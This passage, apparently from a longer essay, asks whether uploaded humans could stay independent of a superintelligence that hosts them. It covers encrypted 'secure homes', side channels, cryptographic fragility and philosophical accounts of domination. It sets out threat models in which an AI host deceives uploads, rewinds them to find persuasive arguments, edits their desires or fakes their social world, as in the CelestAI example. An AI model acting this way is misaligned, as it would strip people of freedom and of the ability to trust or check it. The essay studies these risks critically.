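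Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, was less hopeful about the computers in use at the time. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley* (2015), he said that computers contain many smaller computers, with designs from the 1980s and 1990s that nobody had rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. He thought engineers would have to rebuild hardware from the ground up to make it truly secure. An upload that owned a computer with these weaknesses could still lose control of it to a remote attacker. It would also have to trust the maker of the chips, which might be a superintelligence.

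Laws alone would not solve this, because someone has to enforce them. Chomanski argues that if we can't trust the people who create uploads, we can't assume the officials meant to protect uploads will be any better. He considers child protection services and research ethics boards as models, and finds little solid evidence that either does its job well.

He would rather let uploads buy protection from competing security agencies, or choose their citizenship so that governments competed for their taxes. He says people are vulnerable to the extent that they badly need something, few others can supply it, and the supplier is free to refuse. Competition would give uploads more suppliers of protection, and even selfish agencies would have a reason to protect uploads well because they would want their money. People could sign a contract with an agency before their brains were scanned.

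An agency might have to move an uploaded client away from an abusive host. This looks practical, since sending the upload's 1.6 petabytes over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection would take about nine hours. But the old host could keep a copy, and the upload might never find out. The hosts would also have to be independent of each other. If one superintelligence ran them all, or had designed the machines they all used, an upload would gain nothing by moving.

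Uploads that did not run too fast could instead live far apart, each at their own well-guarded site. A message takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. An upload running at five times human speed would experience that as 25 milliseconds and barely notice. At 10,000 times human speed, it would feel like 50 seconds, so very fast uploads would have to share a site, and probably a hardware owner, with anyone they wanted to talk to.

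### Chips that keep secrets from their owner

Sandberg also suggests tamper-resistant chips. Some processors already encrypt part of their memory with a key built into the chip, so the computer's owner can't see what a program is doing. The chip can also send outsiders a signed statement of which program it is running. Cloud companies rent these chips to customers who want to keep their data private from the company.

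These chips make many attacks harder, but they have a poor record against people with physical access, which an upload's host would have for as long as it liked. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from several manufacturers' designs, sometimes by attaching cheap equipment to the memory. Manufacturers usually fix the flaws they can, but they often do not promise that their chips will resist someone with physical access.

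Many attacks use side channels, meaning information that a chip leaks while it works, such as how long a calculation takes, how much power it uses and what radio signals it emits. An emulation's memory reads would be a particularly bad side channel because, to save work, the emulation looks up a neuron's synapses only when that neuron fires. A host that watched which parts of memory the chip was reading could see which neurons were firing, even if it could not decrypt any of the data.

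Programmers can hide these patterns with oblivious RAM, a way of storing data that disguises each lookup by also reading and reshuffling other data. *Obelix* (2025), which describes a tool for protecting programs this way, reports that the extra running time was "rather high, especially for large programs", and that the disguised lookups were one of the main causes. An emulation is an enormous program that already spends most of its time looking up data in memory, so oblivious RAM would slow it down severely. The alternative is to update every synapse at every step, which keeps the pattern constant but takes about 27 times as much arithmetic.

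A whole emulation would also be far too big for one trusted chip. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) tests a way around this for language models. A trusted processor scrambles the numbers, for example by reordering and rescaling them. An ordinary GPU does the heavy multiplication, and the trusted processor then unscrambles the result. Attackers try to rebuild the model from the scrambled version. In one such attack, the rebuilt model was 27.4 percentage points less accurate with a new scrambling method than with an earlier one, and the two methods had about the same overhead.

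That is a real improvement, but it shows how much the earlier method gave away. The approach suits language models because multiplication still works on reordered and rescaled numbers. The equations for when a neuron fires mostly don't, so the trusted processor would have to solve them itself. At five times human speed, it would have 20 microseconds for each step.

### Christiano's encrypted home

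Christiano's *Secure homes for digital people* (2021) describes how an upload could protect itself even if an adversary had its code and ran it on the adversary's machines. Programmers would first write a simple virtual home that its occupant controls completely. The upload would choose which messages to receive and how they appeared. It could visit virtual worlds run by other people, return home at any moment, and pause itself for as long as it liked. The home could use terabytes of memory without adding much to the cost of running the person.

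The programmers would then scramble the person and the home together, using a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, and destroy every unscrambled copy. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) includes a formal definition of the technique, which has two parts. The scrambled program must give the same output as the original for every input. And if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs as each other, then no attacker with a realistic amount of time, even on a quantum computer, can tell which one a scrambled version came from:

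|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ a negligible amount

Here C₀ and C₁ are the two programs, iO is the scrambling, and A is the attacker, who outputs 1 to guess that the scrambled program came from C₁. For example, one program might calculate (a + b)² and the other a² + 2ab + b². Once scrambled, they look alike. The guarantee covers only a program's inner workings, not its outputs, so an upload could still reveal its own secrets by talking.

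The technique applies to a single calculation, but a person has to keep running for years. Christiano therefore scrambles a controller, a program that moves the upload forward one step at a time:

1. The host gives the controller the upload's encrypted state, along with any new message from outside.
2. The controller checks that the state carries a valid signature, made with a secret key that only the controller contains. If the host has altered even one synapse, the check fails.
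3. It decrypts the state and runs the person and the home for one step.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state, and returns it to the host with anything the upload has decided to say.

The host stores the upload between steps but sees only meaningless data. It can't read or edit the person's thoughts, and it can't force sights and sounds on someone who has chosen to ignore them.

All of this assumes that the host never had an unscrambled copy. If a superintelligence had scanned the person's brain, it could have kept the original scan, and scrambling a later copy would not erase the original.

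### A single timeline

The encrypted home does not stop the host from copying or rewinding the person inside. Even without being able to read the encrypted state, the host could save it and restart it from there with a billion different messages, until one got the response the host wanted. Christiano says no ordinary computer can prevent this by itself, because any data it holds can be saved and reused.

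The solution is a small, tamper-resistant device that only counts and signs messages. Each time the host wants to send the upload a message, the device signs it together with the next number, and the controller accepts only the number it expects. Suppose the host makes an offer as message 41, and the upload refuses. The host restores the earlier state and tries a better offer, but the device signs the new offer as message 42. The restored state still expects 41, so the controller won't run. Making a second copy requires the upload to give permission and name a second device.

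This device could be much simpler than a trusted chip that runs a whole mind, so it should be easier to defend. But the upload has to trust that the device's maker has kept no spare key. Alternatively, the upload could send each message to a trusted person or organisation for signing. Either way, as Christiano writes, the "real critical ingredient is me trusting someone on the outside".

Christiano also describes a version that needs even simpler devices. Each one holds two secrets and can reveal either, but never both:

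1. Before each step, the upload has a list of 100 such devices.
2. The host supplies a new message and a list of 100 fresh devices for the following step.
3. The controller turns these into a string of 100 ones and zeros, using a formula that in practice never gives the same string for two different messages.
4. Each digit decides which secret the host must reveal from the corresponding device. The controller runs only if it gets all 100 correct secrets.

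If the host rewinds the upload and tries a different message, it gets a different string, and at least one device would have to reveal its second secret, which it can't do. But an upload that received one message a minute would use up 144,000 devices a day, and it would still have to trust their manufacturer.

Quantum physics might remove the need for trust. A quantum computer can hold a secret that nobody can copy, and the controller could require the host to irreversibly change this secret before every step. Christiano gives the idea at least an 85% chance of working, but says it needs new research. It would fail against anyone with a quantum computer big enough to run the whole person. The protection would also begin only after the upload had set up the secret, so a host with an earlier copy could duplicate that copy and set up a separate secret for each duplicate.

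### What the host could still do

Nothing in this scheme can force a host to run an uploaded person. No encryption could prevent the host from deleting the upload or pausing it forever.

The single timeline makes deletion worse, because the counting device is designed to prevent anyone from restarting an old backup. To bring someone back, rescuers would need the backup and every signed message the person had received since, in order. A hostile host would be unlikely to hand those over. Uploads could let a group of trusted outsiders authorise a restart, but those outsiders could then also authorise a rewind.

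The upload could check whether the host was slowing it down. It could send a random number to a trusted clock, which would return the number and the time with a signature that the host couldn't forge. If an hour had passed outside during what felt like a minute, the upload would know and could refuse to cooperate, although it couldn't speed itself up.

The host could also isolate an upload, because it would control the upload's connection to everyone else. If the host cut that connection, an upload that had retreated into its home to ignore a cruel host would be in comfortable solitary confinement. Uploads with secure homes could talk privately whenever the host let their messages through, and checking each other's signatures would prevent the host from faking a conversation.

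The home's software might also have bugs. Christiano notes that an adversary could try trillions of malicious inputs to find one that made the home leak its occupant's code. He thinks this would be fatal with today's programming methods unless the home was extremely simple. A single timeline would help less than it might seem, because the attacker could look for the bug in its own unoccupied copy of the home's software.

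Finally, the host could persuade the upload to give up its protection. Christiano suggests that people might prevent themselves from seeing their own code, so that nobody could talk them into handing it over. That protects against one disastrous decision, but an upload that hoped to keep up with a superintelligence would need to discuss science, law and politics with it for years, and could be misled about any of them.

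Encryption would probably remove most of the reasons for abuse, because a host that could not force an upload to work, study its mind or experiment on its copies would have little to gain by mistreating it. This would protect uploaded people from some of the worst things that could happen to them, but a host with nothing to gain from an upload might also have no reason to keep it running.

### Encryption against speed

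The largest practical problem is speed. In 2021, Christiano estimated that indistinguishability obfuscation would slow computation by a factor of around ten billion. At that rate, an upload that would otherwise run at five times human speed would need 63 years to experience one second.

Christiano suggests obfuscating only a small controller, rather than a whole person, and protecting the rest with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it can't read. For example, someone could hide the numbers 3 and 4 by adding the secret numbers 50 and 60. A host that saw only 53 and 64 could add them to get 117, and the person who hid the numbers could subtract 110 to get 7. Real schemes also allow multiplication, and therefore any calculation. Christiano guesses that the slowdown from this encryption would eventually be a factor of 100 to 1,000.

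Another method makes the host prove that it has done a calculation correctly, so the controller only has to check the proof. Christiano imagines that this would slow the computation by a factor closer to 2 than to 100. But the method stops only tampering, and the host could still read everything unless the data was already encrypted.

Christiano would not be surprised if clever combinations eventually brought the total down to a factor of 2, but also finds 10 or 10,000 plausible. The table applies these guesses to an upload that could run at five times human speed without encryption.

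| Slowdown from encryption | Speed compared with a biological human | Experience in one calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times faster | 5 years |
| 2 | 2.5 times faster | 2.5 years |
| 10 | half as fast | 6 months |
| 1,000 | 200 times slower | about 2 days |
| 10,000 | 2,000 times slower | about 4 hours |
| 10 billion | 2 billion times slower | 0.016 seconds |

With a tenfold slowdown, the uploaded person would think at half the speed of a biological human. They would think faster than a biological human only under the most optimistic figure.

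The true figures could be worse, because the fivefold speed depends on skipping synapses that have no signal to carry. A computer that can't read the data can't identify those synapses, so it would have to update them all. Twenty thousand H100s could then run the upload at about a third of human speed at best, before any slowdown from encryption. A further hundredfold slowdown would leave the upload with about 27 hours of experience a year. Christiano hopes that the regular structure of a brain simulation will allow shortcuts. It may, but a shortcut that depended on which neurons were firing would reveal some of what the person was thinking.

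A rich upload could make up for some of the slowdown by renting more hardware. Offsetting a factor of ten would take ten times as many chips, at around $3.5 billion a year, and communication between the chips would limit how much speed they added. A superintelligence that owned its machines would not need to hide from its host, so it would avoid both the slowdown and the expense.

Uploads also could not get around the problem by keeping one slow, encrypted copy at home and sending fast, unprotected copies out to work, because a single unprotected copy would give the host the whole person, with all their memories and weaknesses. Christiano expects the protection to remain too expensive for most digital people and hopes that most of them will have other reasons to feel safe.

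### Codes that a superintelligence might break

All these schemes depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Nobody has proved that no quick solution exists, and a superintelligence might find one. In 2026, researchers using AI systems well short of superintelligence began to find weaknesses in real cryptography.

In July, the AI company Anthropic announced two results its researchers found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use.

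Anthropic's next results, in November, are more relevant to uploads. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Several new encryption standards and the main methods of homomorphic encryption are based on lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic patterns that make encryption more efficient. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger.

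For a rough idea of the difference, compare 2ⁿ with n^(log₂ n), a typical quasi-polynomial formula. Doubling n from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies the first by about 10³⁰¹ but the second by only about two million. Engineers usually respond to better attacks by making keys longer, but longer keys would add much less security against an attack like this than the engineers had expected.

The result does not break the encryption that people use. CIRG found that against the current American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. It would also need a large quantum computer. Anthropic reported no better attack for ordinary computers and no attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions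 about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that lattice-based cryptography is not broken. But CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon.

An upload could therefore choose encryption based on unstructured lattices, which seems safer. But CIRG describes such systems as less efficient, so the upload would run even more slowly.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods or publish the attacks. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and were unrelated to the lattice results. They also said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have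 always existed", which means that people had been relying on that cryptography without knowing about them.

A superintelligence still might not be able to break every code. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that weakening a mathematical assumption is different from breaking a working system. Even a proof that P = NP, which would mean that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also fairly easy to solve, might not help an attacker if the solving method was still too slow in practice. Some codes may be secure against any mind, but an upload would have to choose one without knowing which they are.

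Ordinary users can switch to a new code when an old one fails, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the middle of 2027. Uploads could switch too, but their host could have saved a copy years earlier, encrypted with the old code. If the host ever broke that code, it would have the person as they were on the day the copy was saved. Unlike most secret messages, the copy would not lose its value after a few decades. If a code had a 1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 63% chance of failing within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

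Cryptographers have a method whose security doesn't rely on a problem staying unsolved. They split each number into random shares and give them to different hosts. To store the number 7, they might give three hosts the numbers 52, 31 and 24, which add up to 107, and keep only the last two digits of any total. A host can't learn anything about the number from its own share, however intelligent it is. The hosts can calculate with the hidden numbers, but they have to exchange messages for every multiplication.

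Splitting an emulation into shares held by different hosts would make it run very slowly unless the hosts were close together. Each exchange between hosts 1,000 kilometres apart would take at least 10 milliseconds. An emulation that needed one exchange for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time would therefore run at least 100 times slower than a person. The method also fails if the hosts pool their shares, so at least one host would have to be outside the superintelligence's control.

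## Whether control of the hardware leaves humans dependent despite equal ability

Uploaded people with capability parity might still depend on a superintelligence if it owned the data centres they ran on. The argument that they would has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People want parity with a superintelligence so that they no longer live at its discretion.
2. Uploaded people will run on hardware that the superintelligence controls.
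3. Whoever controls the hardware has power over the minds that run on it.
4. Anyone subject to another's power depends on them, even if they never use it.
5. So uploading people does not by itself end their dependence, even if it gives them capability parity.

Even if this conclusion is right, uploaded people might still become independent by some further step, and they might be better off than biological people who were just as dependent.

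### Is independence the reason for wanting parity?

Someone who wants parity only to understand a superintelligence's mathematics may not care who owns the hardware. Other people don't want independence at all. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as hoping that humans will be "the family pet" of intelligent machines.

Even people who only want to understand the AI need some independence from it. They hope to check its claims for themselves, and an upload can't do that if its host can change what it reads or remembers. The host could alter even a brilliant uploaded mathematician so that a false proof looks right to them.

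Equal ability would still remove one cause of dependence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that people can safely give power to a central bank partly because legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. A legal right to overrule a superintelligence would be of little use if nobody understood its decisions well enough to exercise it. Reforming institutions would not help, because the problem would be the gap in ability. Uploads as capable as the superintelligence would not have this problem, but they would still need a way to enforce their decisions.

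Understanding whoever controls the hardware is not enough to make an upload independent of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave who gradually learns to read his master's moods and please him, and so suffers less interference. The slave is better off, but most people would not call him freer, because his master has as much power over him as before. Similarly, an upload might predict exactly what its host would do next and still be unable to prevent it.

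### Control of the hardware as control of the mind

The premise that a superintelligence will control the hardware is likely to be true if superintelligence comes first and builds the emulations. But humans might own the machines instead, or several independent AIs might compete to host people, though an upload could switch hosts only if its current host let it leave.

The premise that controlling hardware gives power over the minds running on it is harder to deny. Whoever controls the hardware could pause, copy, rewind or edit an unprotected upload. Encryption might prevent most of this, but they could still stop running the upload.

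In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person interferes with your choice by removing one of your options, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it to you, or credibly threatening to do any of these. If an upload's virtual house had a door to the outside, the host could remove the door, take a week of computing time from the upload for opening it, or hide where it led.

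A host that could edit an upload's mind could change what the upload wanted. One theory holds that people are free as long as nothing stops them from doing what they prefer. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, describes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's objection that, on this theory, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Few prisoners could do this, but a host might make an upload love its confinement by adjusting some synapses. Even sincere reports of contentment from every upload would therefore be weak evidence that they were free.

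### The kindly master

Pettit defends the idea, which goes back to ancient Rome, that freedom is the absence of domination. Someone dominates you in a choice if they have the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Roman writers held that a slave was unfree even if his master was kind and let him do as he liked, because he could do so only while the master allowed it.

One of Pettit's modern examples is an employee whose boss could fire them for their political opinions but lets them speak freely. Another is a person who finds every door open, though a doorkeeper could shut any of them. Pettit says the doorkeeper has "standby control", even if every door stays open for the person's whole life.

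People can be dominated without knowing it. If you discover that a stranger had this kind of power over you last year, Pettit would say you were not fully free then, although you felt free. An upload that had never heard of its host would be in the same position.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to a superintelligence that wishes people well. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, remarked in 1970 that computers might keep humans as pets if we were lucky. Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. Power is compatible with freedom only if the people subject to it can challenge its use and stop it when they are not convinced. Citizens can overthrow their government as a last resort. But writers on superintelligence generally expect it to defeat any attempt to limit its power, so humans would survive only because it wanted them to.

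Sparrow expects people in this position to try to please the AI, as dogs and cats try to please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about its reaction. Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly would not solve the problem, and that concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop research that might lead to superintelligence.

Sparrow's argument relies on humans being too weak to resist, partly because the AI would outwit them. Uploads as capable as the AI would be harder to outwit. But they would have to plan any revolt in their host's memory, and if the host could read their minds, it could pause them before they finished.

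### Does power matter if nobody uses it?

Critics of Pettit have long argued that what matters is how likely people are to suffer interference. Suppose an AI host has a one in a million chance of mistreating an upload, while a human government that the upload can vote out has a one in a hundred chance. Most people would sensibly choose the AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Pettit replies that a very benevolent master makes you safer, but you become freer only if the master has less power over you.

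The critics seem right about what to choose if the odds are known. But an upload would have trouble learning the odds, because all its evidence about the host's character would pass through the host's machines. Uploads might also live very long. If a host's goodwill had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 39% chance of failing within 500 years (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39).

Critics can also object that if the mere ability to interfere takes away freedom, nobody has ever been free, because enough of your neighbours could always join forces against you. Pettit requires only enough security for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, a standard he calls the eyeball test. Laws provide much of this security, but social norms and the fear of disgrace can provide some.

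Uploads would probably fail the eyeball test with a host, even though people usually pass it with their neighbours. Neighbours would have to agree on an attack and risk punishment, whereas a single host could act alone, and an isolated upload could not tell anyone what the host had done. A superintelligence might still want a reputation for keeping its word. One commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that it might preserve humans to show possible alien trading partners that it can be trusted. That would give humans some protection, but they would not want to rely on it.

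Luck objects that Sparrow's reasoning would also apply to God. God, as many philosophers conceive of God, could interfere in human choices at will, and nobody could overthrow God. If domination is always bad, people should hope that God does not exist. Anyone who would welcome a perfectly good God must therefore accept some kinds of domination.

Luck also imagines a future in which an AI helps humans live in great luxury. The luxury corrupts them, and they decide to attack alien civilisations that might later become a threat. An AI that could never act against human interests would let the attack go ahead, but one that dominated humans could stop it, which seems the better future. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as possible while something can still stop them when that is right.

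This is a reason to accept domination in some circumstances, but not to deny that it is domination. Luck supports the argument with the example of parents, who have power over their children and arguably should. The comparison is least convincing for uploads as capable as the AI, because parents' power is justified largely by what children can't yet do. Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

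Some people hope to avoid the problem by building an AI that could never want to harm anyone. Sparrow accepts that humans might stay free alongside such a superintelligence, but doubts that anyone could build one or that it would count as an agent. Luck answers the doubt about agency by pointing out that decent people are still agents even though they can't bring themselves to want to torture a child.

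A better solution might be a host that had to obey its uploads. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her a drink, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A host that followed rules written by its uploads would be in Bob's position, provided the uploads could enforce those rules, as Andrea could by breaking open the cupboard if Bob cheated.

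The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks people object more to being treated as inferiors than to being dominated. As Pettit describes this view, people are inferior only if they are aware of the other party's greater power, and the stronger party can avoid making anyone inferior by neither using nor endorsing that power. Kolodny also limits the idea to relationships between humans. On this account, a discreet AI host might not make uploads its inferiors, though Kolodny accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable in itself.

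### Could a superintelligence be like the laws of physics?

Every decision a person makes happens because particles in the brain obey physical laws, yet most people still think they make decisions. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, Nesov argues that people could live inside a superintelligence much as they already live under physical laws. It might run their minds and predict and carry out their choices, and those choices could still be theirs.

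Nesov compares this with a computer running a program. The computer does all the work, but it has to follow the program's instructions. If it changes a step, it is running a different program. So a superintelligence that faithfully ran an uploaded person would have to let that person's own thinking determine their decisions.

People are harder to pin down than programs, because what they decide depends heavily on what happens to them. A superintelligence could leave someone's brain alone and still lead them to almost any decision by choosing their experiences. Nesov therefore proposes a test of whether a decision is legitimately someone's own:

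1. Consider all the lives the person might lead, under every possible set of influences. This whole collection depends only on what the person is like, and not on which life actually happens.
2. Set aside the lives in which something rewrites the person's brain or manipulates them. Keep those in which they think for themselves, perhaps with gradually improving tools and no superintelligence around.
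3. See what the person decides in the lives that remain. Taken together, these show what the person would legitimately decide.

Suppose a host asks an upload to approve a new power station. The approval is legitimate if the upload would usually agree after discussing the proposal with friends and thinking it over for a month, but not if it would agree only after the host had rewound the upload thousands of times to find the most persuasive argument.

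Under this test, a superintelligence can't make people's decisions for them, because it has to find out what they would decide. Nesov concludes that humans would not become unnecessary just because something far more powerful existed. The test is useful for a host that wants to respect people, and it would rule out much subtle manipulation.

The test would be hard to apply. Somebody has to decide which lives involve manipulation, and Nesov would mostly leave that decision to the person living them, which is somewhat circular. Running each life in full would create a new person. At $8,000 per hour of experience, running 100 versions for a year would cost about $7 billion. A superintelligence might predict the results without running the lives, but the upload would have to trust its predictions.

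A commenter objected that people might let the AI decide everything and never develop skills such as self-control. Nesov replied that their decisions could still be worked out from the possible lives. His reply explains how human decisions could still exist, but it does little for people who have stopped making them. Nesov admits that the proposal may be too transhumanist for most readers, since humanity might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination.

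Depending on a host, meaning whoever controls the hardware, differs from depending on physics. Physics has no aims, and it constrains the superintelligence as much as it constrains humans. A host can pursue aims, such as winning a person's vote, by choosing whom to interfere with and when, and it can try another argument if the first one fails.

Pettit similarly distinguishes being unable to do something from depending on someone else's will. If a landslide blocks a road, you can't use it, but nobody has made you unfree. If a guard could close the road whenever he liked, you would depend on his will even on days when you drove straight through. People can also obstruct you without dominating you. In an example from *Digital Domination* (2025), someone gets on a train a few stops before you and unknowingly takes your favourite seat, which spoils your plan but doesn't put you under their control.

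Nesov and Pettit could both be right, because they address different questions. Nesov asks whether a decision is really the person's own. Pettit explicitly sets aside the problem of free will and asks whether anyone else could overrule the decision. A slave can reach a decision entirely his own after careful thought and still need his master's permission to act on it. Similarly, an upload could pass Nesov's test and remain dominated, because the host would decide whether to respect its decisions.

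### Biological humans would be dependent too

Staying biological would not make people independent of a superintelligence, which could still cut off their food or electricity, or kill them. Nesov assumes that if humanity has a future, it will be under some form of superintelligent government, even if people succeed in aligning AI. An uploaded person might therefore argue that it doesn't matter who controls the hardware, since the AI would have power over everyone anyway.

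This objection succeeds against anyone who claims that uploading makes humans dependent. It does not refute the argument's narrower conclusion that uploading fails to end their dependence. But it means that people deciding whether to upload should compare the kind of dependence they would have as uploads with the kind they would have otherwise.

Uploading would make it much easier to control people closely. To change a biological person's mind, an AI has to persuade, threaten or drug them, or operate on their brain, whereas the host of an uploaded person could do it by changing a file.

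Bostrom and Shulman point out that uploads would also be more tempting to conquer than humans. An army that massacres a human population destroys the economy it hoped to take over, but an attacker could replace uploads with obedient minds, leave the hardware intact and keep its output.

Wars and confiscations might also happen more often per calendar year in a society that ran fast. If uploads running at 100 times human speed had one such upheaval every 50 years they experienced, there would be two per calendar year, and a biological person would have to survive 160 of them in an 80-year life. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that humans would need extremely stable peace and protection of property.

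A participant in the discussion of *A world of competing human emulations* argues that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever before. Another participant replies that people would plan very carefully once uploading looked practical. That may be true if human engineers develop uploading over decades, but there might be little time to plan if a superintelligence suddenly offered it.

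On the other hand, uploading would free people from ageing, disease and hunger, and backups could protect them from accidents. It might also save their lives if an AI wanted the Earth's surface for something else. The discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises the possibility that digitising everyone would take fewer resources than any other way of keeping humanity alive while AI industry expanded across the planet. Uploads would survive the loss of breathable air. But they would need working computers at every moment, and would rely almost entirely on one supplier for them.

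How much freedom people would lose by uploading depends on who or what runs the hardware. A superintelligence that could scan anyone by force could turn a biological person into an upload at any time, so having a body would be little protection. A body does protect people against a company or a less capable AI, so they would give up more protection by uploading onto machines run by one of those.

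### Becoming independent later

Uploads with capability parity would know as much about computers as the superintelligence does, so they might use that knowledge to escape their dependence. They could try to do it in stages:

1. They gain control of some robots and a workshop.
2. They build a small, simple computer that they understand completely.
3. They use it to check the designs for larger machines and build those too.
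4. They build their own power supply and move onto the new machines.
5. They persuade the host to delete its old copies of them.

The host could stop the uploads at any stage, but they would need its permission most at the beginning. An upload has no body, so it would need robots to build anything itself, and its commands to them would have to pass through the host's machines. The host could block those commands, or show the uploads a virtual workshop where they seemed to be succeeding. Friendly biological people could build a real workshop, but the superintelligence could probably stop those people too. The uploads also could not be sure that the host had deleted every old copy of them.

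Inspecting computers would be an easier start than building them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that governments could check private computers by sending in a digital inspector with full access. It would report whether anything criminal was happening and then lose its memory of everything else. All sides could read its source code beforehand. Uploads and a superintelligence could use such inspectors on each other without revealing their private thoughts to each other. But an inspector that ran on the host's hardware would be no more trustworthy than the host, so the two sides would first need a neutral machine.

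The uploads and the superintelligence could also govern the hardware jointly. For example, the machines might accept changes only with a key from each side. Or each side could host the other, with the uploads hosting part of the superintelligence, so that each could retaliate against a shutdown. That would come close to parity of power, as long as the superintelligence had no backup elsewhere. If it had one, a mutual shutdown would kill the uploads, while the superintelligence would lose only a part it could replace.

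The best time to bargain for safeguards such as inspection rights and a separate power supply would be before uploading, because people would have little left to bargain with afterwards. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov thinks humanity's share of the future will depend on what happens before AIs gain an overwhelming advantage. Until then, humans would still control power stations and chip factories, and could make these safeguards conditions of their cooperation.

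Uploads that were given their hardware by a superintelligence could still be independent of it, provided it could not take the hardware back. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a colony whose distant rulers mostly leave it alone. Its people are not free, because the rulers could interfere whenever they liked. If the colony becomes independent, its people gain freedom even if their new government passes more laws than the old one did. It would make little difference whether they had won independence by revolt or been given it, as long as the empire could not take it back. A superintelligence might easily be able to take back the uploads' hardware, especially if it held most of the world's energy and industry.

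Even an aligned superintelligence might have good reasons not to give humans control of the hardware. It might share the worry in Dearnaley's *3. Uploading* that enhanced uploads would pursue their own ambitions at everyone else's expense. It could reduce this risk by giving the hardware to institutions that many people controlled, but it would then be deciding how humans governed themselves.

### Five possible hosts

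Uploads' dependence would vary with the host's aims and with who owns the machines. If humans survive but an AI decides the conditions of their lives, they are in its custody, even if those conditions are pleasant.

| Situation | Capability parity | Parity of power | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aligned AI hosts uploads and never interferes | Possible, if it gives them enough hardware and helps them enhance themselves | No | Its goals change, someone else seizes the machines, or people stop making decisions |
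| An aligned AI hands over the hardware | Possible, if the uploads can keep improving their machines | Possible, if the AI can't take the hardware back | The machines have hidden faults, or some uploads dominate everyone else |
| An indifferent AI keeps uploads in custody | Unlikely, because it has no reason to give them much hardware | No | It slows, stores or deletes them when it has a better use for the machines |
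| A misaligned AI uploads people for its own ends | Only if clever uploads are useful to it | No | It copies and edits them, or deceives them about the world |
| Humans own hardware that an AI designed | Possible, but limited by how much hardware they own | Partial | The design contains a backdoor, only the AI can repair it, or the human owners abuse their power |

An aligned AI that hosted uploads and never interfered with them would probably give them very good lives. Many people would reasonably prefer this to being independent but poorer and in more danger. But the uploads' only protection would be the AI's continued goodwill and its ability to keep their hardware safe from others.

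Uploads in the custody of an indifferent AI would depend on needing few resources to survive. Nesov expects even slight concern for humans to be enough for an AI to keep them, but a commenter replied that this balance is fragile, since AIs that valued humans slightly less would let them die out, and AIs that valued them slightly more would share power. Another repeated Yudkowsky's point that leaving the Earth its sunlight would be as small a sacrifice for a superintelligence as a couple of dollars is for a billionaire, yet billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. People do spend some money on saving endangered species, so custody is possible, but uploads would have no more say in its terms than those species do.

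A misaligned host might also make uploads believe they had reached parity. The essay *varieties of doom* discusses CelestAI, a fictional superintelligence that looks after uploaded people. CelestAI could be each person's only companion, but people would resent constantly watching it outdo them. So it surrounds them with friends, and everyone they meet is CelestAI in disguise. An upload in such a world could win every argument and make discoveries that its colleagues admired without ever learning how far behind CelestAI it was.

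Owning AI-designed hardware would give people more power than custody would, because they could control the buildings and the electricity supply. Ownership would work best if several independent groups owned the machines and could repair them without the AI's help. But it would protect only the owners. If a company owned the machines, the people running on them would depend on the company, and other humans could dominate them even if the superintelligence had no power over them.
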